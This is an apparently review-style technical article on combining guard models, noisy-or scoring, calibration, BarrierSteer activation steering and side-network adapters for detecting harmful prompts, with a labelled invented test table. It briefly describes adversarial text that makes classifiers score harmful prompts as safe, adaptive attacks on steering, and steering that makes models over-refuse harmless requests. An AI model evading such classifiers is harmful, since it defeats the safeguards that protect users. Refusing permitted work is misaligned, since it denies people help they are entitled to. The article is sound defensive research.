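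These rates imply that both monitors in that pair wrongly flagged the same 0.2 per cent or so of harmless prompts. This overlap is about twenty times what independence predicts, but it lowered the total false-alarm rate only from 1.99 to 1.8 per cent. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors also missed the same requests more often than independence predicts. When Karne held the total false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, no pair using the "any" rule beat the best single monitor, and all seven together missed 184 requests.

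A second detector helps more when an attack targets only the first. Leong added text to harmful prompts that made one classifier score them as safe. Llama Guard, which the attack had not targeted, still flagged 37 of the 49 attacks that got past the first classifier. But in a test that attacked two related classifiers at once, both classifiers' scores fell below the threshold for flagging on 11 of 20 prompts.

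All of these detectors look for harm in general. Detectors that each target a different harm, such as fraud or violence, may miss fewer of the same inputs, but many harmful inputs will fall into only one detector's category. The other detectors can help with those inputs only if they also flag harms outside their own categories.

*GLiGuard* (2026) shows how the "any" rule can help on one dataset and hurt on another. This small guard model has one output for overall safety and another for harm categories, and it flags a prompt if either indicates harm. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, this raised F1 from 95.8 with the safety output alone to 99.0. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which has more borderline prompts, F1 fell from 73.0 to 69.0. When a third output, which detects attempts to get around safety training, could also trigger a flag, F1 fell further to 66.9. The average over five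 datasets hardly changed. It was 87.0 with one output, 87.7 with two and 87.3 with three. GLiGuard's outputs were trained together, so separately trained detectors might overlap differently.

### Combining weak scores

The "any" rule discards information when it turns each score into a yes or no. Suppose a veiled blackmail threat scores 0.4 for harassment and 0.4 for privacy. With thresholds of 0.5, neither detector fires, and this borderline harm gets through. The noisy-or rule combines the scores instead:

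1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

For the threat, this gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, which is above the threshold.

The table compares three rules on the scores of fifteen detectors. If all the detectors use the same threshold, taking the maximum score gives the same verdicts as the "any" rule.

| Scores | Maximum | Average | Noisy-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 0.4, the rest at 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
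| One at 0.6, the rest at 0 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| All at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

Averaging makes little sense for category detectors, because fourteen correct zeros dilute the score of the one detector that has found something. It is more reasonable for detectors that do the same job, though even there it beat Karne's best single monitor for only one of 21 pairs. Noisy-or can flag an input that every detector scored close to "no", as it does in the last row with fifteen scores of 0.05.

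Whether that flag is right depends on what the scores mean. *UNO* (2019), which uses noisy-or to combine image sensors, lists two assumptions: each cause can produce the effect by itself, and other causes don't change its ability to do so. The first is natural for harm detection, since one violation makes an input harmful. The second is harder to accept, because if the harassment and privacy detectors both respond to the same mention of photos, noisy-or counts one piece of evidence twice. Even if each score of 0.4 is an accurate probability, the chance that at least one category applies could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and 0.64 is correct only if the two violations are independent given the detectors' input.

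A learned combiner can estimate such dependence from data. The combiner in *pRSL* (2021) keeps the noisy-or form but gives each input label its own probability of triggering the result, so an unreliable detector can have less influence. Other combiners could learn that two detectors often respond to the same words. All of these combiners need examples labelled for every category, including rare combinations, and no single team at the three-team company has these.

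The best rule also depends on which mistake is worse. *AILuminate* (2025), a later MLCommons benchmark, combines several evaluator models to judge chatbot responses. MLCommons chose the rule that best avoided passing harmful responses and gave repeatable results, and it keeps the rule secret so that developers can't tune their models to it. A chat service that cares about over-refusal might choose a different rule.

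### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often inputs violate its category, so that about 40 per cent of the inputs it scores at 0.4 are violations. The maximum rule needs scores that are comparable across detectors, because otherwise a detector that routinely gives high scores will decide most cases. Noisy-or depends on calibration even more, since it treats the scores as probabilities and combines them by multiplication.

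Good classifiers aren't necessarily well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest guard models in its tests but gave less reliable confidence estimates. Qwen3Guard also made more mistakes with over 90 per cent confidence than the paper's own model did. Noisy-or can't correct such a mistake, because its result is never lower than the highest score.

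*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models and four guard models as moderators. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which converts each score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by a constant T, and converts the result back to a score. Fitting one T per model cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. No verdict changed, because the scaling keeps each score on the same side of 0.5.

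The same correction can change a noisy-or verdict. Suppose two detectors each give 0.25, so noisy-or gives 0.44 and the input gets through. With T = 2, each score becomes 0.37 and noisy-or gives 0.60. The system now blocks the input, although each detector still gives it less than a 50% chance of being harmful. A company that recalibrates one adapter therefore has to retest the whole set, even if that adapter's own verdicts stay the same.

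Calibration also depends on how common the harm is. About half of Hu's test items were harmful, whereas harm in a chat service may be rare. If a detector calibrated on a balanced set gives 0.4, and only one real message in 100 violates its category, the true probability is about 0.7 per cent, assuming nothing else about the messages changes. Two such scores would combine to about 1.3 per cent rather than 64 per cent. Each team should calibrate its detector on the traffic the combined system will receive, or at least adjust for the difference in how common the harm is.

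Calibration also doesn't stop a model from missing harm. A fraud adapter can correctly judge that a message isn't fraud without helping to detect stalking. The guard models in Hu's test raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models and were better calibrated, but several missed more harm outside the areas their documentation covered.

### How BarrierSteer combines 14 constraints

A combined score can also change what the model writes. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proposes BarrierSteer, a system in which small networks read a frozen language model's activations as it generates each token. Each network, called a constraint, outputs a number that is zero or higher if the model's internal state looks safe and negative if it looks unsafe.

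To test combination, the researchers trained 14 constraints separately, one per harm category, using responses to 320 prompts from each category. The constraints edit activations and are not LoRAs. Otherwise the setup is close to the three-team company's, with an independently trained component for each category on a shared language model, Qwen2-1.5B.

The state is safe in every category if the lowest of the 14 values is at least zero. The minimum has sharp corners where one constraint takes over from another, which makes it awkward to use for steering. BarrierSteer replaces it with a smooth formula, known as log-sum-exp. For K constraints with values b₁ to b_K, the joint value is

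B = −(1/κ) · ln(e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb_K))

where κ controls how closely the formula follows the minimum.

The size of the error follows in two steps. Let m be the true minimum. The sum contains the term e^(−κm), and none of its K terms is larger, so the sum lies between e^(−κm) and K · e^(−κm). Taking the logarithm and dividing by −κ gives

m − (ln K)/κ ≤ B ≤ m

The formula therefore never overstates safety and understates it by at most (ln K)/κ. For 14 constraints and κ = 10, the gap is at most about 0.26. If any constraint is negative, the joint value is negative too, but it can also be negative when every constraint is slightly positive.

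This resembles noisy-or, because weak warnings add up. If two constraints are at 0.05 and the rest are far above zero, the joint value at κ = 10 is about −0.02. However, the published algorithm corrects the state only if at least one individual constraint is negative, so it makes no correction here. The trigger is thus an "any" rule, and false alarms can accumulate over the 14 constraints and the hundreds of tokens in an answer.

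Once a constraint turns negative, the joint value determines the correction. Let u be the movement of the state from one token to the next. BarrierSteer makes the smallest change to u that satisfies

∇B · u + αB ≥ 0

where ∇B is the direction in which B rises fastest and α sets the strength. If B is −2 and α is 1, the movement must raise B by about 2, which would bring it back to zero if the formula were a straight line. With α at 0.1, the required rise is only 0.2.

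### What the combination achieves and costs

Tran and colleagues tested the 14 constraints on 1,120 new prompts, 80 per category, with α = 1. The table shows the percentage of responses that a classifier labeled harmful.

| Set-up | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|
| No constraints | 22.77 |
| One constraint, average of 14 | 4.74 |
| All 14, using only the two most violated | 10.60 |
| All 14, exact solver | 1.82 |
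| All 14, formula with κ = 10 | 8.48 |
| All 14, formula with κ = 1 | 4.26 |
| All 14, formula with κ = 0.01 | 0.86 |

Single constraints also strongly reduce harm outside their own categories. Their scores correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 1,120, so each constraint was apparently tested on all 14 categories. The defamation constraint alone reduced harmful responses from 255 to 33. At most 80 of the prompts were about defamation, so it must have prevented at least 142 harmful responses in other categories. Like AlignGuard's image adapters, the constraint seems to have learned something much more general than the category it was trained for.

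Adding constraints doesn't always improve on this. At κ = 10, where the formula stays within 0.26 of the true minimum, all 14 constraints together leave more responses harmful than any one of them alone, and the weakest single constraint leaves 6.61 per cent harmful. Using only the two most violated constraints is worse still. Concentrating the correction on those constraints may make the state violate the others more.

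The best results come from settings at which the formula no longer approximates the minimum. At κ = 0.01, the possible gap is 2.64/0.01, or 264. When κ times each constraint's value is small, the formula reduces to roughly

B ≈ average of the constraints − (ln K)/κ

Unless the constraints take values in the hundreds, the joint value is then strongly negative whatever the model writes, so each correction pushes hard in the average direction of all 14 constraints. The fall to 0.86 per cent may be due as much to the force of that push as to combining 14 kinds of knowledge. Raising α for a single constraint until it pushed equally hard would help separate the two effects.

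A hard push can also make useful answers useless, which a harm classifier isn't designed to detect. Tran and colleagues didn't measure usefulness for the 14-constraint set. The closest evidence is in their appendix, where they used the same language model with four constraints trained together on general harm. They set κ to 100, so the formula closely followed the minimum. Over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused, and MMLU is the percentage of general-knowledge questions answered correctly.

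| Strength α | Successful attacks (%) | Over-refusal (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 28.0 | 55.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 29.4 | 55.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 76.9 | 37.8 |

Without steering, attacks succeeded 23.9 per cent of the time and the MMLU score was 55.7. Gentle steering therefore stopped almost all of these attacks with only minor side effects. At α = 1, the strength used in the 14-category test, the model refused three-quarters of the harmless prompts and its MMLU score fell by a third.

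A low κ appears to add to the damage. Reducing κ from 100 to 1 on a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, lowered the MMLU score from 71.0 to 44.3 with α fixed at 0.2. The 14-category result used a κ of 0.01 and a higher α. The 0.86 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that a company could combine 14 constraints and still have a useful assistant. A test at α = 0.01, with both over-refusal and harm reported, would be much more informative.

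BarrierSteer's mathematical safety guarantee applies to the learned constraints and a simplified account of how the model's state changes, but not to the text the model produces. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a state can satisfy every constraint and still lead to harmful output. On Gemma-2-9B, attacks designed to work against the active defence succeeded at least 53 per cent of the time at every strength tested, even where standard attacks never succeeded.

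Extra constraints add little time to steering, which takes 1.3 milliseconds per token with four constraints and 8.8 with 60. The exact solver takes about 275 milliseconds with 60 because it handles every constraint separately.

### Sharing the base model's computation

BarrierSteer is fast because its constraints use activations that the base model has already computed. LoRA detectors can't reuse those activations, but Disentangled Safety Adapters (Krishna et al.) can, so any number of them can run alongside a single pass of the base model.

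Krishna and colleagues compared several designs on Qwen2.5-7B. The simplest is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. A bypass network passes information through a series of small layers, each of which also reads the matching layer of the base model. The most elaborate, a side network, is a narrow, 25-million-parameter copy of the base model that also reads the base model's activations at every layer. For comparison, they trained a separate model the same size as the side network and a LoRA detector on a full copy of the base model.

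The table shows the extra computation, as a share of the base model's computation, and the AUC for four tasks. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Extra computation | Hate speech | Unsafe prompts | Unsafe responses | Made-up facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate small model | under 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
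| Linear probe | almost 0 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Bypass network | 0.18% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Side network | 0.77% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LoRA detector | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The side network matches or beats the LoRA detector on three tasks and comes within 0.01 on the fourth, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Its small lead on unsafe prompts and responses may not mean much, because Krishna and colleagues suspect they didn't find the best training settings for the LoRA. The side network's lead over the separate small model is more convincing. Both have 25 million parameters, but only the side network can use what the base model has already computed, which helps most in detecting made-up facts.

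At these rates, fifteen side networks would add about 12 per cent to the base model's computation, compared with 1,500 per cent for fifteen LoRA detectors. Fifteen linear probes would add almost nothing. A company using side networks or probes therefore has little need for a router to save computation, and running every detector avoids the risk that a router sends a harmful input to the wrong one.

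The same design can connect a detector to an adapter that changes answers. Krishna and colleagues trained a second adapter to produce its own scores for the next token, and mixed them with the base model's:

λ · (base model's scores) + (1 − λ) · (adapter's scores)

If the detector classifies the prompt as safe, λ is 1 and the base model answers alone. Otherwise λ drops, and the safety adapter partly or fully determines the response. In the best case, this method kept 98 per cent of the base model's score on a conversation benchmark and cut its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much a model helps with forbidden requests, by 93 per cent. An ordinary always-on safety LoRA achieved the same reduction but kept only 90 per cent of the conversation score. The two adapters together added less than 2 per cent to the computation.

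These results don't show how a large set of adapters would behave. Krishna and colleagues never combined more than two, and their detectors cover broad tasks rather than a full list of harm categories. AUC averages over all thresholds, while fifteen detectors with a joint false-alarm limit of 1 per cent must all use very strict ones. Because the detectors use the same activations, all fifteen could miss a harm that the base model represents poorly.

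## Harms that no adapter was trained on

Running every adapter on every input doesn't close a coverage gap. The three-team company has no stalking adapter, so it can block a request for help tracking an ex-partner's car only if the request resembles something another adapter has learned to flag. The size of the gap depends on how often the resemblance is close enough for that adapter to flag the request.

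### Leaving categories out of training

Nobody can collect test examples of a harm that nobody has thought of, but researchers can imitate one by hiding a known harm from a detector during training. A leave-one-category-out experiment has four steps:

1. Train a detector on every category and record its score on test examples from one of them, such as fraud.
2. Delete all the fraud examples from the training data and train a new detector with the same settings.
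3. Test the new detector on the same fraud examples.
4. Repeat the process for each of the other categories.

If the two scores are close, training on the other categories was enough for the detector to recognise fraud, whereas a large drop means that it needed examples of fraud.

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) ran a variant of this experiment on LEG, a small detector with 86 million parameters. LEG labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words that make it unsafe. They picked four topics at random from the WildGuardMix dataset and removed them all at once, rather than one at a time. The table gives F1 on each topic.

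| Topic | Included in training | Removed from training |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Scores on three of the four topics hardly change. Islam and Surdeanu consider 62.2 reasonable for an unseen topic, but F1 probably makes LEG's detection look better than it is. WildGuardMix assigns these topics only to unsafe prompts, so each topic's test set may contain no safe prompts, which would make false alarms impossible. In that case F1 equals 2R/(1 + R), where R is the share of harmful prompts detected, and a score of 62.2 would mean LEG caught about 45 per cent of the copyright prompts, compared with 77 per cent after full training.

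The other three topics were also less novel than they seem. The researchers removed disinformation campaigns but kept "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation". Violence is similarly close to hate speech. *Palette*'s tests with omitted domains also showed that related categories affect one another much more than distant ones do. Of the four removed topics, copyright has the fewest obviously related ones in the list, so it is probably the best guide to a really new harm.

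The test prompts all came from the same dataset as the training prompts, which also helps the detector. A LEG model of the same size, trained on every topic, scored 86.9 on WildGuardMix but only 55.3 on ToxicChat, which contains real user prompts. False alarms contribute to that drop, so it isn't strictly comparable with the drop on copyright. Still, an unfamiliar source can evidently hurt detection at least as much as an unfamiliar topic.

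### Familiar words, law and context

A new harm is easier to detect if it comes with familiar signs of danger. To test how much LEG depends on particular words, Islam and Surdeanu hid the words it had most confidently marked as unsafe. For a version trained on the Aegis 2.0 dataset, hiding one word lowered F1 from 86.5 to 66.7, and hiding three lowered it to 40.4. For the WildGuardMix version, hiding three words lowered F1 only from 87.1 to 77.0. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because hiding "kill" in "how to kill someone" removes the harm as well as the clue. Still, dependence on particular words explains how a detector with no training on violence could recognise a violent request, since words like "kill" also appear in threats and hateful messages.

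Requests that violate copyright often contain no words that signal harm. "Write out the first chapter of this novel" is a violation only if the novel is still under copyright, and the prompt doesn't include that information. Even after full training, LEG was worse at marking the unsafe words in copyright prompts than in any of the other 13 categories tested, with an F1 of 47.7.

Adapters trained on other harms can catch some stalking requests and miss others. A request to track someone's phone "without her knowing" contains a clue that also appears in fraud and hacking requests, but a question about which gyms are near a certain address has no such clue.

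Specialist language can also make harmful content look ordinary. Choi and colleagues retrained their detector, ExpGuard, without its financial, medical and legal examples. On specialised prompts, F1 fell from 93.3 to 85.3, so general training was enough to detect most of these harms. On responses, F1 fell only from 92.7 to 92.0. A harmful answer may spell out what a technical question only implies, so it is worth checking responses as well as prompts. But the general training has to be broad. Three older moderation tools, including OpenAI's, had F1 scores below 1 on the same prompts, perhaps because polite technical questions contain little of the abusive or explicit language that such tools are meant to detect.

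### Why narrow adapters may miss more

LEG learned a single distinction between safe and unsafe from all the topics that remained in its training data. A set of narrow adapters does not learn that same distinction, especially if each adapter learns not to flag the harms the others cover.

Suppose we describe each request with two numbers, g for how much it resembles harmful requests in general and v for how much it involves violence. A violent threat is (1, 1), a fraudulent request is (1, 0) and a harmless question is (0, 0). A general detector must flag both the threat and the fraud, so it can rely on g alone. A violence adapter must flag the threat but not the fraud, and since both have the same g, it has to rely on v. If a stalking request is (1, 0.3) and both detectors use a cut-off of 0.5, the general detector flags it and the violence adapter doesn't. The fraud and self-harm adapters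 could also miss it if it scores low on the features specific to those harms.

If the violence team instead used only harmless requests as counterexamples, its adapter could rely on g and would probably catch the stalking request too. This may be one reason AlignGuard's image adapters and BarrierSteer's constraints reduced so much harm outside their own categories. Orgad and colleagues found that different harms depend partly on the same weights in a language model, so adapters may well have a shared signal to use. Training them to separate the categories makes them less likely to use it.

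The methods that help adapters combine without interfering with each other, such as *Palette*'s penalty on outside effects and the "none" examples for RouteGuard's specialists, could therefore widen the coverage gap. None of the studies here ran a leave-one-category-out test on a set of adapters trained this way. LEG's results are probably too optimistic for such a set, and a company shouldn't assume that three specialists together work as a general detector.

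### How guard models do on real policies

General guard models also have large gaps when tested against the rules that organisations write. *Poly-Guard* extracted more than 1,000 rules in over 400 risk categories from more than 150 policy documents, used language models to write over 100,000 examples, and tested 19 guard models. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.835 on cybersecurity and 0.053 on risks taken from the EU's AI Act, a far larger difference than the one between hate speech and identity misrepresentation on Instagram. Many of these rules lie outside the guard models' own taxonomies, so a low score can reflect what the developers chose to cover rather than a failure of training, though users are exposed to the harm in both cases.

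In the social media domain, the guard models' precision averaged 0.701 and their recall averaged 0.479. On average, about 70 per cent of what they flagged was harmful, but they missed just over half of the harmful examples. *Poly-Guard* concludes that guard models avoid false alarms by letting more harmful content through.

That isn't true of every model, because the averages include several that hardly flag anything. WildGuard, for example, caught 85.1 per cent of the harmful examples from messaging and posting platforms. Its F1 of 0.760 implies a precision of about 0.69, which is lower than its recall. Since half of the examples are safe, these figures also imply that it wrongly flagged nearly 40 per cent of the safe ones. The designers wrote those to resemble violations, so the rate on everyday messages should be much lower. A company can choose a guard model that misses less, but over-refusal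 will increase.

Newer versions of Llama Guard cover more harms. Across 23 Instagram categories, average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth. On misinformation it rose from 0.045 to 0.692, so the first version's training on other harms had barely transferred. LEG, by contrast, transferred perfectly to disinformation, but its training data included a closely related harm. Broader coverage may have slightly reduced performance on hate speech, where F1 fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third and fourth versions.

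### Four ways to catch the rest

A company can add something to its specialists to catch harms they don't cover. The main options catch different things:

| Remedy | Catches best | Tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm detector | New harms that resemble familiar ones | Harms that depend on law or context | More false alarms |
| "Other" output | Clearly unsafe inputs that fit no category | Harms that look safe | Special training |
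| Review of uncertain inputs | Borderline cases | Confident mistakes | Reviewers' time |
| Guard model that reads a policy | Harms that someone has described | Harms that nobody has described | Slow, expensive checks |

A general detector is the easiest to add. The company should train it on every kind of harm it has data for, without training it to ignore any of them. Such a detector can also be fast and use little memory. On an Nvidia H100 chip, LEG takes about 8 milliseconds per prompt and uses 1.7 gigabytes of memory, while the smallest Llama Guard 3 takes 59 milliseconds.

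False alarms can be a bigger drawback than computation, and their rate depends heavily on the training data. When Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG on XSTest's harmless prompts, the 86-million-parameter version wrongly flagged 40 per cent of them after training on Aegis 2.0 but only 5.6 per cent after training on WildGuardMix. These false alarms would add to those of the specialists.

### Recognising that a harm fits no category

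An "other" output lets a system report that an input is harmful even though no listed category fits. Separate adapters can't produce this output by themselves. The fraud adapter, for example, outputs "none" for both a stalking request and a cake recipe, because neither is fraud. An "other" output has to come from a model that has the whole list of categories.

A policy can treat "other" as one more category, as the Bluesky policy does with "other-unsafe". In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Shieldstral chooses this label if the label's score is above 0.5 and higher than the scores for the nine specific harms. But such a catch-all is hard to learn even with training examples. LEG's F1 on WildGuardMix's "others" topic was 79.8, its second-lowest among 14 categories.

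*ProGuard* teaches a model to compare each input with the list of harm categories in its prompt. Its designers labelled about 87,000 texts, images and text-image pairs using a taxonomy of 11 broad categories and 28 narrower ones. During training, they randomly deleted categories from the list. The model had to choose the correct category if it was still listed, and otherwise recognise that none fitted and suggest a name for the risk.

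The model earns 0.5 for correctly deciding whether the risk is on the list, and up to 0.5 more for the right category or a good name. To grade a name, the designers compare it with synonyms for the hidden category. If the closest synonym has a similarity of s, where 1 is identical, the name earns

(s − 0.7) / 0.6

or nothing if this is negative. A similarity of 0.85 therefore earns 0.25, half of the maximum. A second, more lenient formula gives some credit to names that are only roughly right.

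The test removed half of the categories from each taxonomy. Models had to detect whether an unsafe input fitted any remaining category and, if it didn't, name the risk. The table shows averages over seven test sets.

| Model | Spotting unlisted harms (F1) | Naming them (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| ProGuard (7B) | 62.3 | 21.4 |
| ProGuard (3B) | 49.4 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.4 | 13.0 |

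The ProGuard paper found that the two commercial models tended to force unlisted harms into the listed categories. However, Gemini was better than ProGuard at choosing the right category from a complete list on all four taxonomies from outside the project, and it gave better names on two of the seven test sets. ProGuard had the advantage of being trained on this task with the same scoring formula, and both commercial models are old by the standards of late 2026.

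An F1 of 62.3 is also less impressive than it looks. If the removed categories contain half of the examples and F1 treats unlisted harms as the positive class, a model that always answers "fits no category" would score about 67, with a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent. *ProGuard* doesn't report precision and recall separately, so it is hard to tell how well its model distinguishes unlisted harms from other examples.

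The test also provides little evidence about new harms. LEG had no training examples of its removed topics, but ProGuard trained on examples from its full taxonomy, with only the category names missing from some prompts. ProGuard therefore learned to detect when a list of categories is incomplete, which is useful to a company with an incomplete list but doesn't help with harmful content that looks safe.

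If the system only blocks requests, forcing a harm into an existing category does no damage, because the system still blocks a stalking request that it labels as harassment. The "other" output matters more when the label determines the reply, or when staff use it to decide which adapter to build next. If a hundred requests were labelled "covert tracking", staff would know that the company needs a stalking adapter.

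### Sending uncertain inputs to review

A system can also block inputs that are clearly harmful, pass those that are clearly safe, and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. This relies on the detector being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that guard models' confidence often doesn't match their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input, such as records of an AI agent's actions or conversations judged under a custom policy. Every public guard model they tested had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of more than 30 percentage points on at least one of three benchmarks.

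UniGuard is a detector with 0.6 billion parameters. Its developers rewrote 1,000 safety cases in up to five formats, including a prompt, a conversation and an agent's record, and trained the detector to give consistent answers across them. The training penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, because reviewers see only the doubtful verdicts and so can't correct confident mistakes. Average calibration error fell to about 8 points.

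Calibration raised the share of cases that the detector was confident enough to decide by itself from 34–42 per cent to 73–78 per cent. About a quarter still needed review, which would be 250,000 messages a day for a service that receives a million. Ordinary traffic contains more easy cases than these benchmarks, so the share that needs review should be smaller in practice.

Review works best for borderline harms, such as a veiled threat that scores just below two adapters' thresholds. It works less well for harms outside every category, because each adapter may correctly score the input far below its threshold. Pham and colleagues don't claim that UniGuard can handle entirely new kinds of harm.

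### Guard models that read a policy

The company could cover stalking without any training by writing a rule against it and giving the rule to a guard model that takes policies as input at run time. The guard model can apply the rule immediately, whereas a new specialist adapter needs labelled examples and perhaps an updated router.

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models on DynaBench, a set of conversations with custom rules. Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed taxonomy, detected about 2 per cent of the violations, while DynaGuard, which takes the rules as input, detected 67 to 69 per cent. The difference overstates the safety benefit of taking rules as input, because DynaBench includes rules such as "Never use emojis", which a harm detector is not meant to enforce.

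The figure for Qwen3Guard is also in doubt. Feng and colleagues reported an F1 of 3.7 for the 4B version on DynaBench, while Pham and colleagues reported 70.4. Their scores for the 4B DynaGuard are close, at 72.0 and 75.5. The two teams may have presented the policies to Qwen3Guard or converted its labels differently.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a more relevant test, with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 safety policies in areas such as fraud, privacy and sexual content. The policies have three levels of difficulty. The easiest contain about 16 independent rules, the next add exceptions and conditions, and the hardest express everything in invented concepts that a model can learn only from the policy. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model listed exactly the rules that were violated. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score of the models tested, and gpt-oss-safeguard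 is OpenAI's open model for applying written policies.

| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

An exact match is a much stricter standard than blocking requires. The average conversation violates five to seven rules, so a model could find all but one and still fail. When Zhang, He and colleagues counted individual errors, GPT-5.5's list differed from the correct one on 10 per cent of the rules that appeared in either list at the easiest level, 15 per cent at the next and 31 per cent at the hardest. Many of the errors came from matching keywords. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim the chatbot had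 quoted or denied as one it had endorsed.

A stalking rule would probably need exceptions, such as for people trying to find their own phone or check their car for a hidden tracker, so the middle column is the most relevant to the company. In that column, checking one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard's score from 2.0 to 42.3. Some of that gain comes from the researchers placing the relevant exceptions beside each rule. The method also needs about 29 calls per conversation instead of one. In *LPG* (2026), the guard model first works out what the user wants, then checks only the rules that seem relevant.

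A guard model may also follow its original training instead of the policy. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard scored 100 under one of five policies, 42 under another and 0 under the other three, which is consistent with its verdicts hardly changing with the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests for this with pairs in which the same image breaks one policy but not another, and a model gets credit only if it judges both cases correctly.

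Specialist adapters are still needed even when a model can read a written policy. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, the larger model judged only 46.3 per cent of inputs correctly under every policy at once. The company also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it. A written rule could protect users from stalking while a team collects the data for an adapter.

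OpenAI also considers this kind of model too slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content, so its internal version uses small, fast classifiers to select what the model examines. If the three-team company used its existing adapters as this filter, they would probably miss most stalking requests, and the guard model could not apply the new rule to them. A general detector would be a better filter, especially with a low threshold, because the guard model can reject its false alarms.

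## Testing a set of adapters together

A general detector or a new written rule can close part of a coverage gap, but it could also interfere with the other components. The company therefore needs a test it can repeat whenever the set changes. The test should also show whether a harmful request got through because of interference or a coverage gap.

### The test table

Each row of the test table is a version of the system, and each column is a group of test prompts. The company runs the same prompts through every row, with the same settings and the same judge. It needs five kinds of row:

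| Row | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Base model | Harm and over-refusal before any adapter |
| Each adapter alone | The adapter's own performance and its spillover |
| Pairs of adapters | Which adapters disturb each other |
| Full set | What users will get |
| One adapter trained on all categories | Whether a single adapter can learn them together |

The jointly trained adapter is a control. The teams have to pool their data to train it, and it should be trained on each category's examples as often as the separate adapters were. AlignGuard's joint adapter may have done badly partly because it was trained on each category's examples less often.

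Most columns hold harmful prompts from a single category. One column holds prompts that fall under several categories, such as the blackmail message, and another holds prompts about harms that no team trained on, such as stalking. Someone outside the teams should write the prompts for this last column, and the teams shouldn't see them before the test. Leave-one-category-out results can suggest how well a detector handles unfamiliar topics, but this column tests the finished adapters.

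The last column holds harmless look-alikes. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses 18 types of harmless prompt that sound dangerous, including ambiguous words, figures of speech and professional questions. A company could use that list to check that its own look-alikes aren't all of one type. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of refusals in models that accept images, at first used too narrow a sample because it took prompts from the top of a file in OR-Bench, a collection of borderline but harmless requests. The file was sorted by category, so the sample covered only deception and harassment. The study then took 30 prompts from each of ten categories and found a larger rise in refusals than before.

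### Own-category loss and over-refusal

Let hᵢ(S) be the share of category i's harmful prompts that get through when the set S of adapters is on. Then

own-category loss on i = hᵢ(all adapters) − hᵢ(adapter i alone)

This is the same number as the interference on i, calculated from the requests that get through rather than the ones the system blocks. If o(S) is the share of harmless look-alikes that the system refuses or flags, then

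rise in over-refusal = o(all adapters) − o(no adapters)

Losing 6 points in a merge is serious for an adapter that lowered harm by 10 points but minor for one that lowered it by 60. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by measuring retention, the share of an adapter's improvement over the base model that remains after merging. In this example, the weaker adapter retains 40 per cent of its improvement and the stronger one 90 per cent. The paper also reports the lowest retention in the set, because a good average can hide a badly damaged safety adapter. Its published figures come from a simulator and pilot runs, so its definitions are more useful than its results.

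### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. They show results for the three-team company's model after the company merges its adapters, and each column is based on 300 prompts. The last column gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses, and the others give the percentage of harmful prompts that it fails to refuse.

| Set-up | Violence | Self-harm | Fraud | Several categories | Unlisted harms | Look-alikes refused |
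|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 30 | 40 | 35 | 38 | 4 |
| Violence alone | 4 | 18 | 36 | 20 | 25 | 7 |
| Self-harm alone | 15 | 5 | 38 | 24 | 33 | 6 |
| Fraud alone | 19 | 29 | 8 | 22 | 30 | 6 |
| Violence + self-harm | 4 | 6 | 36 | 16 | 24 | 9 |
| Violence + fraud | 5 | 18 | 9 | 12 | 22 | 10 |
| Self-harm + fraud | 14 | 13 | 9 | 14 | 28 | 8 |
| All three | 4 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 21 | 15 |
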